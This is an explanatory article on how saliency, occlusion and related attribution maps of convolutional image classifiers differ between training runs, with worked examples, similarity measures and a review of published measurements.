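# How saliency and occlusion maps of convolutional networks vary between training runs

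## What do saliency and occlusion maps show, and what changes between training runs?

An attribution map scores each part of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, which sorts photographs into classes such as dogs and trucks, the map is usually a heat map laid over the photograph. Two of the simplest kinds, the saliency map and the occlusion map, date from papers published in 2013. Researchers use them to check whether a classification depends on the object in the picture or on something beside it.

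Each saliency or occlusion map comes from one trained network. Because training involves chance, training again on the same data produces a network with different weights but usually nearly the same accuracy. Its map of the same photograph may differ from the first network's map.

A training set-up here means an architecture, a task, a dataset and a training procedure, with everything fixed except the random choices. A run is one complete training from random starting weights, and a "network" is always the result of one run, with its own final weights.

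### From pixels to a class

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer contains filters, small grids of weights that are often 3 by 3. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero, and a pooling step shrinks the map, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found that filters in the second layer of one such network respond to corners and colour edges, while some in the fifth respond to whole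 objects such as keyboards and dogs.

The last layers combine the remaining values into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_j) over all classes j, where S_c is the logit of class c. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise because the dog logit went up or because some other logit went down.

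The weights start as random numbers, which is called initialisation. The training program feeds the network a small random batch of labelled images and uses a loss function to measure how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient of the loss for every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, the weights settle in one of many regions where the loss is low, so different starting weights and different batches lead to different final networks. *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level* (Martins, 2021), a master's dissertation on how maps vary, starts from this observation.

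### Two ways to score a pixel

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the saliency map with a linear classifier. If a class score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. These derivatives make up the saliency map, and a single backward pass computes all of them. A value of 4 at a pixel means that brightening it by a tiny amount raises the logit by about four times that amount, though larger changes may have quite different effects.

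Researchers process the raw derivatives in different ways. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that whether to take absolute values depends on the images. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black. In photographs, the derivatives are positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, and absolute values produced clearer maps. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map black. Martins differentiated the probability of the predicted class instead of the logit and normalised the maps to one. These choices affect how different two maps appear.

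The occlusion map needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings, and proceeded as follows:

1. Cover one part of the image with a grey square, the window.
2. Run the altered image through the network.
3. Record the new probability of the correct class at the square's position.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

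Low values in an occlusion map mark the regions that the classification depends on. Some maps show the drop in probability instead, so high values mark these regions. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball", for a ball elsewhere in the picture.

An occlusion map requires a new prediction for every position of the window. Martins used an 8 by 8 pixel window on 128 by 128 pixel images, with a stride of eight, so one map took 256 predictions. Halving the window's side and the stride would take 1,024. The window size also affects the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background and got blank maps with windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels, because too much of the ball stayed visible. With a ball 19 pixels wide,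 the highlighted area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball.

### Both maps for a four-pixel image

In an invented example small enough to work out by hand, each image is a two-by-two grid of grey pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In class A, the top row is brighter on the left and the bottom row is brighter on the right. Class B is the reverse. The network has a single filter, one pixel high and two wide, with weights +1 and −1, so it subtracts the right pixel of each row from the left one. After the ReLU, the last layer multiplies the top-row result by 4 and the bottom-row result by −5, then adds the two. The sum is the logit of A, and the logit of B is always 0.

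The example image belongs to class A and has pixel values of 1.0 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.8 and 1.0 in the bottom row. The filter outputs 0.5 and −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0.5 and 0. The logit is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.88. The occlusion map uses a one-pixel grey window (0.5) and a stride of one.

| Pixel | Brightness | Derivative of the logit | Absolute value, rescaled | Probability of A when covered |
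|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | +4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Top right | 0.5 | −4 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Bottom right | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

The saliency and occlusion maps agree on the top-left and bottom-left pixels. The top-right pixel has as large a derivative as any, but covering it doesn't change the logit because the pixel was already the same grey as the window. At the bottom right, the derivative is zero because the ReLU outputs zero and a tiny change to the pixel leaves it there. Covering that pixel is a large change. It makes the row 0.8 and 0.5, so the filter gives 0.3 and the logit falls by 1.5.

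### Five related methods

Several later methods build on these two ideas:

- **Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the derivatives of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps, averaged them into one weight per feature map, and added up the maps with those weights, keeping only positive values. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in one common architecture, and in their example it resembled an occlusion map at a fraction of the cost.
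- **Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed the vanishing derivative. Their method averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies each average by the pixel's change in value, so that the scores add up to the change in output.
- **SmoothGrad.** This method of Smilkov and colleagues averages the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.
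- **SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scored a feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature joins the ones already present, over all possible orders of joining. The number of orders is enormous, so practical versions estimate the average, often by random sampling.
- **LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (super-pixels), greyed out random subsets of them, and fitted a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The coefficient of each patch is its score.

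### What differs between two runs

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes several sources of randomness in a training run. The starting weights are random. The training program shuffles the data before dividing it into batches. Many set-ups also alter the training images at random (augmentation), and many use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. A single number, the seed, can determine all of these random choices.

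Hardware is another source of variation, and no seed controls it. Graphics processors (GPUs) may carry out the same additions in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In one test, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Users can switch the effect off in the software library that the 2021 paper tested, but this reduces speed by about 15%.

Differences this small grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes runs on a GPU, with everything else held constant, in which the weights diverged within 100 steps; on an ordinary processor the runs gave identical predictions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), slightly changing a single starting weight made pairs of short runs disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. When initialisation, data order or augmentation was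 varied alone in the same study, the variance in accuracy after one pass through the data was only 25 to 40% lower than when all three varied together, so fixing the initialisation leaves much of the variation in place.

Accuracy barely reflects the differences in maps between training runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small architecture with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The accuracies averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Test accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one run over another.

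### Randomness inside the explanation method

A map can also change while the network stays the same. Comparisons between training runs have to exclude this explainer randomness. Bansal and colleagues studied it in trained networks, using 1,735 photographs. LIME's maps often changed when they reran it with a new seed, because the method then greyed out different combinations of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that removes the evidence for a class, also gave different maps when the search started from a random point.

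How serious this looks depends on what one averages. Bansal and colleagues also computed a score for how quickly the class probability recovers as the highest-ranked pixels are added back to a blank image. Changing the number of super-pixels shifted LIME's dataset-wide average score about 130 times as much as changing its seed did. But a dataset average can stay the same while individual maps change, and users look at individual maps.

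SmoothGrad and the sampled versions of SHAP use random numbers, but plain saliency maps do not, and neither do occlusion maps with a fixed window, colour and stride. If two networks give different saliency maps or different occlusion maps of the same image, with the same settings, the difference comes from the networks. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that gradients depend only on the function a network computes, whatever weights produce it. Two networks with the same output for every possible image would therefore have identical saliency maps. If their saliency maps differ, the two training runs ended in different functions, even if both networks give every test image the same label.

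The four-pixel set-up can show this. Suppose a second run ends with filter weights −1 and +1 and final weights −4 and 10. For the image above, the filter now gives −0.5 and 0.2, the logit is again 2 and the probability is again 0.88. Both networks classify every image in both classes correctly. The second network's rescaled saliency map is 0 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, the reverse of the first. Covering the bottom right pixel now lowers the probability to 0.50, while covering the top left pixel doesn't change it. Someone with only the first network would conclude that the top row determines the classification.

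Martins described the general problem as N networks of one set-up giving N explanations of a single image. If the networks are equally accurate, which features of a map come from the set-up or the data, and which from that one run? We can answer this in the invented case because we know the task completely. The choice of row is an accident of the run. The signs are common to both networks, since neither has a negative derivative on the diagonal or a positive one off it. Taking absolute values would discard this shared information.

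## How is disagreement between two networks' maps measured?

The two invented networks for four-pixel images gave exactly opposite saliency maps of the same image. Maps from real networks usually overlap in part, so researchers have to measure how much they differ. They have used several measures, and two reasonable ones can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps. In the formulas below, a and b are the two networks' maps, each written as a single list of pixel values.

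### Euclidean distance and its yardstick

Martins used the Euclidean distance between two maps, a and b, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. For the invented networks, a = (1, 1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1, 1), so the distance is √4 = 2.

She averaged these distances in two ways. For one image and N networks:

between-network variability = sum of d over all ordered pairs of different networks ÷ N(N − 1)

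For one network and M images:

between-image variability = sum of d over all ordered pairs of different images ÷ M(M − 1)

Averaging the between-network figure over all images, and the between-image figure over all networks, gives one number of each kind for the whole set-up.

A distance of 2 means little by itself, because it depends on the number of pixels and how the researcher scaled the maps. Between-image variability depends on both in the same way, so it can be used for comparison. Martins expected it to be larger than between-network variability. Equally accurate networks should rely on similar features of a given image, whereas two images, often of different classes, have different features to rely on. If the two kinds of variability are equally large, changing the network alters the map as much as changing the image.

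However, the between-image variability used as the yardstick depends on the choice of images. Each invented network gives one map for every class A image and the opposite map for every class B image. With two images of each class, the between-image variability is 1.33. With three of class A and one of class B, it is 1, although the networks are the same and the between-network variability is 2 in both cases. Martins therefore repeated her measurements with 40 images per class, which noticeably changed the saliency comparison for two of her four tasks. Similar pictures, such as her cartoon faces, should also give a lower between-image variability than varied photographs.

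She also checked whether faint noise, summed over thousands of pixels, dominated the distances. Removing saliency values below 0.025 or 0.05 changed the variabilities by less than 7% on average and their ratio by less than 2%.

Euclidean distance ignores where pixels lie. If a map has a single bright pixel of value 1, moving that pixel gives a distance of 1.41 whether it moves one place or to the opposite corner. A small distance can also hide a change in which feature ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this point in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* about tabular data such as credit records, where people read an explanation as a ranked list. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are only 0.03 apart, but the most important feature is different.

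### Signal-to-noise ratio

With many runs, one can ask how much of a map they share. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score over independently trained networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose half the runs of the four-pixel set-up end with the map (1, 1, 0, 0) and half with (0, 0, 1, 1). Every pixel then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, both lengths are 1, and the SNR is 1.

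The SNR is easier to interpret after conversion to a cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels. It is 1 for maps with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for opposite ones. The conversion follows from the definition of the SNR:

1. Write each run's map as μ + e, where e is that run's deviation from the mean map. The deviations average zero at every pixel, and their squared length averages ‖σ‖².
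2. The deviations of two independent runs are unrelated, so their products cancel on average and a·b averages ‖μ‖².
3. The squared length of each map averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖².
4. The cosine similarity is therefore about ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²), which equals SNR² / (1 + SNR²).

The approximation is good when the maps' lengths vary little from run to run. An SNR of 0.59, the average that Woerl and colleagues obtained for the gradients of one set-up, corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26. An SNR of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, and an SNR of 3 to 0.9. The same steps show that the squared Euclidean distance between two runs' maps averages 2‖σ‖², so it measures only the spread between runs, while the SNR compares that spread with what the runs have in common.

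In the four-pixel case, the value of 0.5 is an average of pairs that agree completely and pairs that have nothing in common. A set-up in which every pair agreed moderately could have the same SNR. Woerl and colleagues pointed out that the SNR doesn't measure the structure of the noise. Fine speckle that no viewer would care about can lower it as much as the highlighted area moving from one object to another. They therefore also computed structural similarity for four images. The explanation methods ranked much the same, though LIME did somewhat worse.

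The mean of a finite number of noisy maps is never exactly zero, so the SNR is above zero even when the maps share no signal. If signed maps are pure noise, the mean over n networks has a length of about ‖σ‖/√n, which gives an SNR of about 0.18 with 30 networks and 0.45 with five. The correction is small for a measured SNR of 0.59 from 30 networks. Subtracting 1/30 from the squared ratio lowers the SNR to 0.56 and the cosine similarity from 0.26 to 0.24. These noise and correction calculations do not come from the paper.

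Taking absolute values has a much larger effect. If the noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, its absolute value has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Pure noise then has an SNR of about 1.3, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.64, because all the maps are positive. Setting negative values to zero instead, as Grad-CAM does in its last step, gives an SNR of about 0.68. A signed map with an SNR of 0.6 may contain more shared information than a non-negative one with an SNR of 1.3, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

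### Structural similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two images inside a small window, usually 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the result over all window positions. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives the usual formula:

SSIM = [(2·ā·b̄ + C₁) × (2·cov + C₂)] / [(ā² + b̄² + C₁) × (var a + var b + C₂)]

Here ā and b̄ are the means inside the window, var a and var b are the variances, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are 0.0001 and 0.0009 for maps with values from 0 to 1. Identical maps score 1, and the lowest possible scores are close to −1. If one window covers the whole four-pixel image, the two opposite maps score −0.996.

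Saliency maps are mostly dark, and SSIM is very sensitive to small differences between dark areas. An all-black image and one with a brightness of 2/255 look the same but score only 0.62, whereas an equal difference near white has almost no effect. Windows in which both maps are exactly zero score 1, so a large shared blank area raises the average. SSIM can also give low scores to fine patterns that look alike. *Understanding SSIM* includes two checkerboards with pixel-sized squares, one the inverse of the other, that are hard to tell apart by eye but score −0.996.

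A low SSIM can also reflect noise in the maps rather than disagreement between the networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for fixed window means and non-negative covariance, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random, uninformative maps therefore score as low as possible. The paper examines a test that compares a trained network with a partly randomised copy, but the argument also applies to two training runs. A method that produces grainy maps will have a low SSIM whether or not the networks rely on different objects. The exact score depends on how the map values are scaled. For unrelated noise with equal means, SSIM is 0.82 if the standard deviation is 0.01 and 0.04 if it is 0.1.

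Rank correlation removes the dependence on scale. Spearman's coefficient replaces each pixel's score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

for n pixels. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) justifies this choice on the ground that an explanation is useful mainly for its ranking of the input's parts. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applies it to independently trained networks. But most ranks in a map belong to unimportant pixels, and changes among them count as much as changes at the top.

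Shared zeros can push the coefficient close to 1. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. The correlation between a trained network's maps and a randomised network's was therefore close to 1 when the maps contained absolute values. Leaving out the black pixels reduced it to about 0.4, while keeping them and restoring the signs reduced it to 0.

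Top-k overlap considers only the highest-scoring pixels. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, defined it as

overlap = (number of pixels in the top k of both maps) / k

Hwang and colleagues instead used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. If two top-three lists share two features, the overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard distance is 0.5. Unlike rank correlation, both measures compare only the top k features, which are the part of the map that a viewer notices. However, they don't account for the order within the top k, and they count a highlight that moves by one pixel as a complete miss.

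The choice of k also determines how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random maps share on average 10% of their top 10% of pixels and 25% of their top 25%. Apicella and colleagues suggested that accidental agreement is more likely for photographs, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than for small tables of data. But the expected fraction is the same for both, although the observed fraction varies less around it when the top 10% contains more values.

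The measures indicate quite different levels of disagreement in a small invented example. The reference map is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and SSIM uses a single window.

| Second map | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two values exchanged | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom two values exchanged | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 1 |
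| All values halved | 0.53 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |

Halving every value in a map leaves its pattern intact, but under Euclidean distance and SSIM this change scores almost as badly as one that makes a different pixel the most important. Rank correlation does not distinguish between two pixels swapping places at the top of the ranking and two swapping at the bottom. The measures also disagree on real maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one method's maps from before and after randomising a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests no change, but an SSIM between 0.45 and 0.56.

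### Can a classifier tell the networks apart?

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, considered cosine similarity and similar measures too insensitive to small but important changes. They collected the maps that two networks produced for the same images and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell from a single map which network it came from. For one pair of networks, their consistency score is

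C = 1 − 2·|accuracy − 0.5|

C is 1 if the classifier can only guess (an accuracy of 0.5) and 0 if it is always right. For more than two networks, C is the average over all pairs. In a trial with SHAP maps from small MNIST networks, the accuracy was 0.5 for a network paired with itself and about 0.975 for networks with different seeds, which gives a C of about 0.05 for the different seeds. Standard statistical tests could not rank the architectures, because the p-values for different networks were all too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

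The score's sensitivity is also its main weakness, because C can be low even when no viewer could see a difference between the maps. Suppose two networks give identical maps of every image, except that the top-left pixel is always 0 in one network's maps and always 0.001 in the other's. A linear classifier with a large enough weight on that pixel is right every time, so C is 0, although the Euclidean distance between the maps is only 0.001. Whether the classifier finds such an offset in practice depends on its settings, since many programs penalise large weights. A low C therefore shows that the two networks' maps can be told apart, but the difference may have nothing to do with the object in the picture.

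The opposite error is possible because the classifier receives one map at a time, without information about which maps belong to the same image. The invented four-pixel networks disagree completely about every image. But with equal numbers of class A and class B images, half of each network's rescaled maps highlight the top row and half the bottom row. The two collections of maps are identical, so the classifier does no better than chance and C is 1. Watson and colleagues' general definition allows other measures, and one that compares maps image by image would avoid this error.

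### Controls

These numbers alone don't show that equally good networks rely on different evidence. A network may have an odd map because it is poorly trained, so the networks being compared need similar accuracy. Martins trained each network until its training accuracy reached at least 95% and had stopped improving by more than 2%. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and kept those within a set tolerance of the best one. They repeated the comparison at ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, which let them check whether the weaker networks were responsible for the disagreement.

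Networks with similar accuracy can label individual images differently. In some of Apicella and colleagues' pools for CIFAR-10, at least two networks disagreed about the label for up to half the test images. A map for "dog" ought to differ from a map for "truck", so Apicella and colleagues compared only pairs of networks that predicted the same class. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) also includes pairs whose predictions conflict, but treats them separately. The distance between maps should be small when both networks are correct and larger when their predictions conflict. The networks in this paper also differ in their training data, and at least one network in each pair must not have been trained on the image, since overfitted networks might agree trivially.

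The networks' confidence can affect the comparison even when they predict the same class. Woerl and colleagues showed that the derivatives of a softmax probability shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Unscaled maps of two very confident networks will therefore have similar values even if their patterns differ, which is a reason to differentiate the logit instead.

To rule out randomness in the explanation method as the source of disagreement, the method has to be run more than once on the same network. Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and for the explainer, and varied one while holding the other fixed. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs per input. The separation was incomplete because, in their tests, the explainer seed did not control one of SHAP's internal sampling steps. For plain saliency maps and fixed-window occlusion maps, a rerun on the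 same network should give a distance of zero apart from rounding, so it checks the code.

The remaining control is a comparison with maps of unrelated images. Photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, so two maps may overlap there even if they have nothing else in common. A baseline of random numbers would not account for this overlap. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps as the threshold when they randomised a network's weights. But when they compared separately trained networks, they used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which they described as the midpoint between no similarity and identity. It is not the midpoint, because SSIM can be negative and its value for pure noise depends on the scaling.

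Random pairs of maps from a single network, as in Martins's between-image variability, also share any features common to all of that network's maps. A stricter baseline would pair one network's map of an image with another network's map of a different image. Both comparisons would then be between different networks, so any extra similarity between maps of the same image must come from the image. The four-pixel networks fail this test because their rescaled maps of the same image are opposite, while one network's map of a class A image is identical to the other's map of a class B image.

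## How much do gradient-based maps change from run to run?

The most detailed measurements come from Woerl and colleagues, who used the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They had in mind researchers who, for example, train a network to predict from tissue samples whether a treatment will work, then look at its maps to learn which features of the tissue matter. For this purpose, anything in a map that depends on the seed is noise. Someone auditing a single network for bias would not treat it as noise, because the audit should find that network's quirks.

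Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of three architectures and two datasets. The architectures were VGG19, a plain chain of 19 layers with weights, and ResNet18 and ResNet101, which have 18 and 101 layers and shortcuts that carry values past some of them. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. The starting weights and the order of the training data varied together between runs, while the data stayed the same. The 30 ResNet18 networks had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so poor training is unlikely to explain the differences between their maps.

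### Eight methods compared

The basic saliency map in this study is the raw, signed gradient of the logit. Woerl and colleagues tested seven other methods, including DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image and traces the differences back to the pixels. They computed Grad-CAM twice, once from the top convolutional layers and once from an intermediate block. Their SmoothGrad maps average Integrated Gradients maps instead of plain gradients.

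The table gives the average SNR over validation images. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the lowest and highest SNR in each row into the approximate cosine similarity between two runs' maps of the same image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, VGG19 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
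| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.25–0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.18–0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.17–0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.06–0.15 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.27–0.50 |
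| Grad-CAM, intermediate | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.27–0.61 |
| Grad-CAM, top | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.40–0.91 |

For plain gradients, the spread between runs is about twice the size of the average map. The gradients of two equally accurate networks point in only loosely related directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratio differed between classes, but Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between an image's ratio and the quality of the prediction. A confident, correct classification therefore doesn't indicate that the map would stay similar if the network were retrained.

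SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, didn't reliably raise the SNR. On CIFAR-10, its SNR was higher than that of Integrated Gradients alone in all three architectures. On Imagenette, it was slightly lower in two architectures and clearly lower in ResNet101. The comparison is rough because Woerl and colleagues used 10% of the validation images for Integrated Gradients but only 50 images for SmoothGrad.

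Grad-CAM looks far more stable than the other methods, but part of its advantage may come from how it builds its maps. Its last step is usually to set negative values to zero, and Woerl and colleagues do not state whether they did this. If they did, the 0.816 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is not far above the 0.68 expected from pure noise. Values of 2.4 and 3.2 are too high to be explained this way.

The maps' low resolution is another reason for caution. A standard ResNet shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a 128 by 128 photograph leaves a top-layer grid of 4 by 4 cells. Maps from two runs can easily match on 16 numbers, especially if the object is usually in the middle. The paper doesn't compare them with Grad-CAM maps of other images, which would show how much of the agreement is specific to the photograph. The problem may be worse for CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't make clear whether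 those images kept their original 32 by 32 pixels. If they did, the ResNets' top layer would have a single cell and the map could not indicate a location.

The low scores for SHAP may partly reflect randomness in the method itself. Woerl and colleagues define an explanation method as a deterministic function of the network and the image, but LIME, SmoothGrad and the sampled versions of SHAP all use random sampling. The paper gives neither the number of samples nor a repeat of any method on an unchanged network, so the measured spread for these methods may include this randomness. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP scores low because it responds very specifically to what each network uses, and therefore reveals more of the differences between networks. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

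SHAP's lowest score, 0.252, is close to the 0.18 that 30 unrelated signed maps would give by chance. Correcting for chance lowers the cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.03.

### The golf ball and the dog

Because the SNR doesn't distinguish speckle from movement of the highlighted area, Woerl and colleagues also relied on examples. They picked four images at random and showed each one's average gradient map over 50 networks beside the maps from two single networks. For the image of a golf ball, the two single-network maps highlight areas that barely overlap, and both maps look very different from the average.

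The two networks are not typical. Woerl and colleagues chose them for their variability and describe them on their poster as "handpicked". Fifty networks form 1,225 pairs, so even a set-up with moderate variation could contain a few pairs as different as this one.

To compare methods, they also searched the images by hand for particularly large variations, and printed maps of an English springer. The maps from intermediate-layer Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME differed strongly in structure between two chosen networks. Top-layer Grad-CAM varied visibly less, though in their view still enough to suggest inconsistent interpretations. When they viewed the maps of many networks in sequence, some of the variation looked like focus shifting between features of the dog, and some looked like background noise.

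Both examples show that changing the seed can move the highlighted area to another part of the object, but not how often this happens.

### Depth, width and nonlinearity

To find out which properties of a network affect the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes that takes little compute to train on. They started with one layer of 3 by 3 filters followed by a linear classifier. They then varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, with and without ReLU and max-pooling, and trained 20 networks for each combination.

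More filters raised the SNR roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, so four times as many filters would double it. More layers lowered it. Adding a nonlinearity, either ReLU or max-pooling, had the largest effect and reduced the SNR sharply. Shallow networks with neither had by far the highest ratios.

Without ReLU and max-pooling, each logit in the linear networks is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its gradient is the same for every image. For these networks, a high SNR therefore means that the runs learned similar templates for "shirt" or "boot", not that they agreed on which part of a particular image mattered.

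In the larger networks, plain gradient maps were also noisier with greater depth. ResNet101 had a lower SNR than ResNet18 on both datasets. But the order was reversed for top-layer Grad-CAM on Imagenette and for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10.

Other changes mattered less:

- **Activation function.** VGG19 used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, on Imagenette, and its gradients were about as noisy as ResNet18's. Sharp corners in the activation function are therefore not necessary for the noise. The table has no VGG19 with ReLU on the same dataset for a direct comparison.
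- **Normalisation.** Networks usually rescale the values inside them to keep training stable. ResNet18 had an SNR of 0.694 when the scale came from the whole batch of images and 0.702 when it came from each image separately.
- **Optimiser.** The main experiments used Adam with a fast training schedule. Thirty ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 30 epochs (passes through the data) were slightly less accurate and had an SNR of 0.79.

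Woerl and colleagues describe 0.79 as similar to their main result and conclude that the fast schedule didn't cause the noise. This holds because the spread is still larger than the average map. But the corresponding cosine similarity is 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the main ResNet18 set-up, so the training procedure affects how much the maps vary.

The main table gives an SNR of 0.589 for the gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette, but the comparison of normalisation methods starts from 0.694 for what seems to be the same set-up. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison may have used fewer networks, since small samples inflate the SNR. A set-up that scores 0.589 with 30 networks would score about 0.69 with six. A different training schedule or set of images could also explain the gap. Differences of about 0.1 between separate experiments in this paper are therefore hard to interpret,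 but comparisons within one experiment are safer.

### Starting weights and data order

Woerl and colleagues use "initialization noise" as shorthand for all the randomness of training, although the paper's title attributes the variation to initialisation. To test the starting weights separately, they ran one experiment in which every ResNet18 run began from the same weights and only the later random choices differed. The SNR rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the location of the highlighted features still varied.

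These two averages allow a rough estimate of how much the starting weights alone contribute. Woerl and colleagues did not make this estimate.

1. An SNR of 0.694 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.325. If the maps are scaled to an average squared length of 1, then 0.325 is common to all runs and 0.675 varies between them.
2. An SNR of 0.830 corresponds to 0.408. Runs with the same start therefore have an additional 0.083 in common.
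3. That 0.083 is the main effect of initialisation, the part of a map that the starting weights determine whatever happens later in training.
4. Dividing 0.083 by 0.675 gives 0.12, or about an eighth of the variation.

This calculation uses averages over images, and it may rest on a single set of starting weights. The discrepancy described above also affects it. With 0.589 as the baseline, the share would be a fifth.

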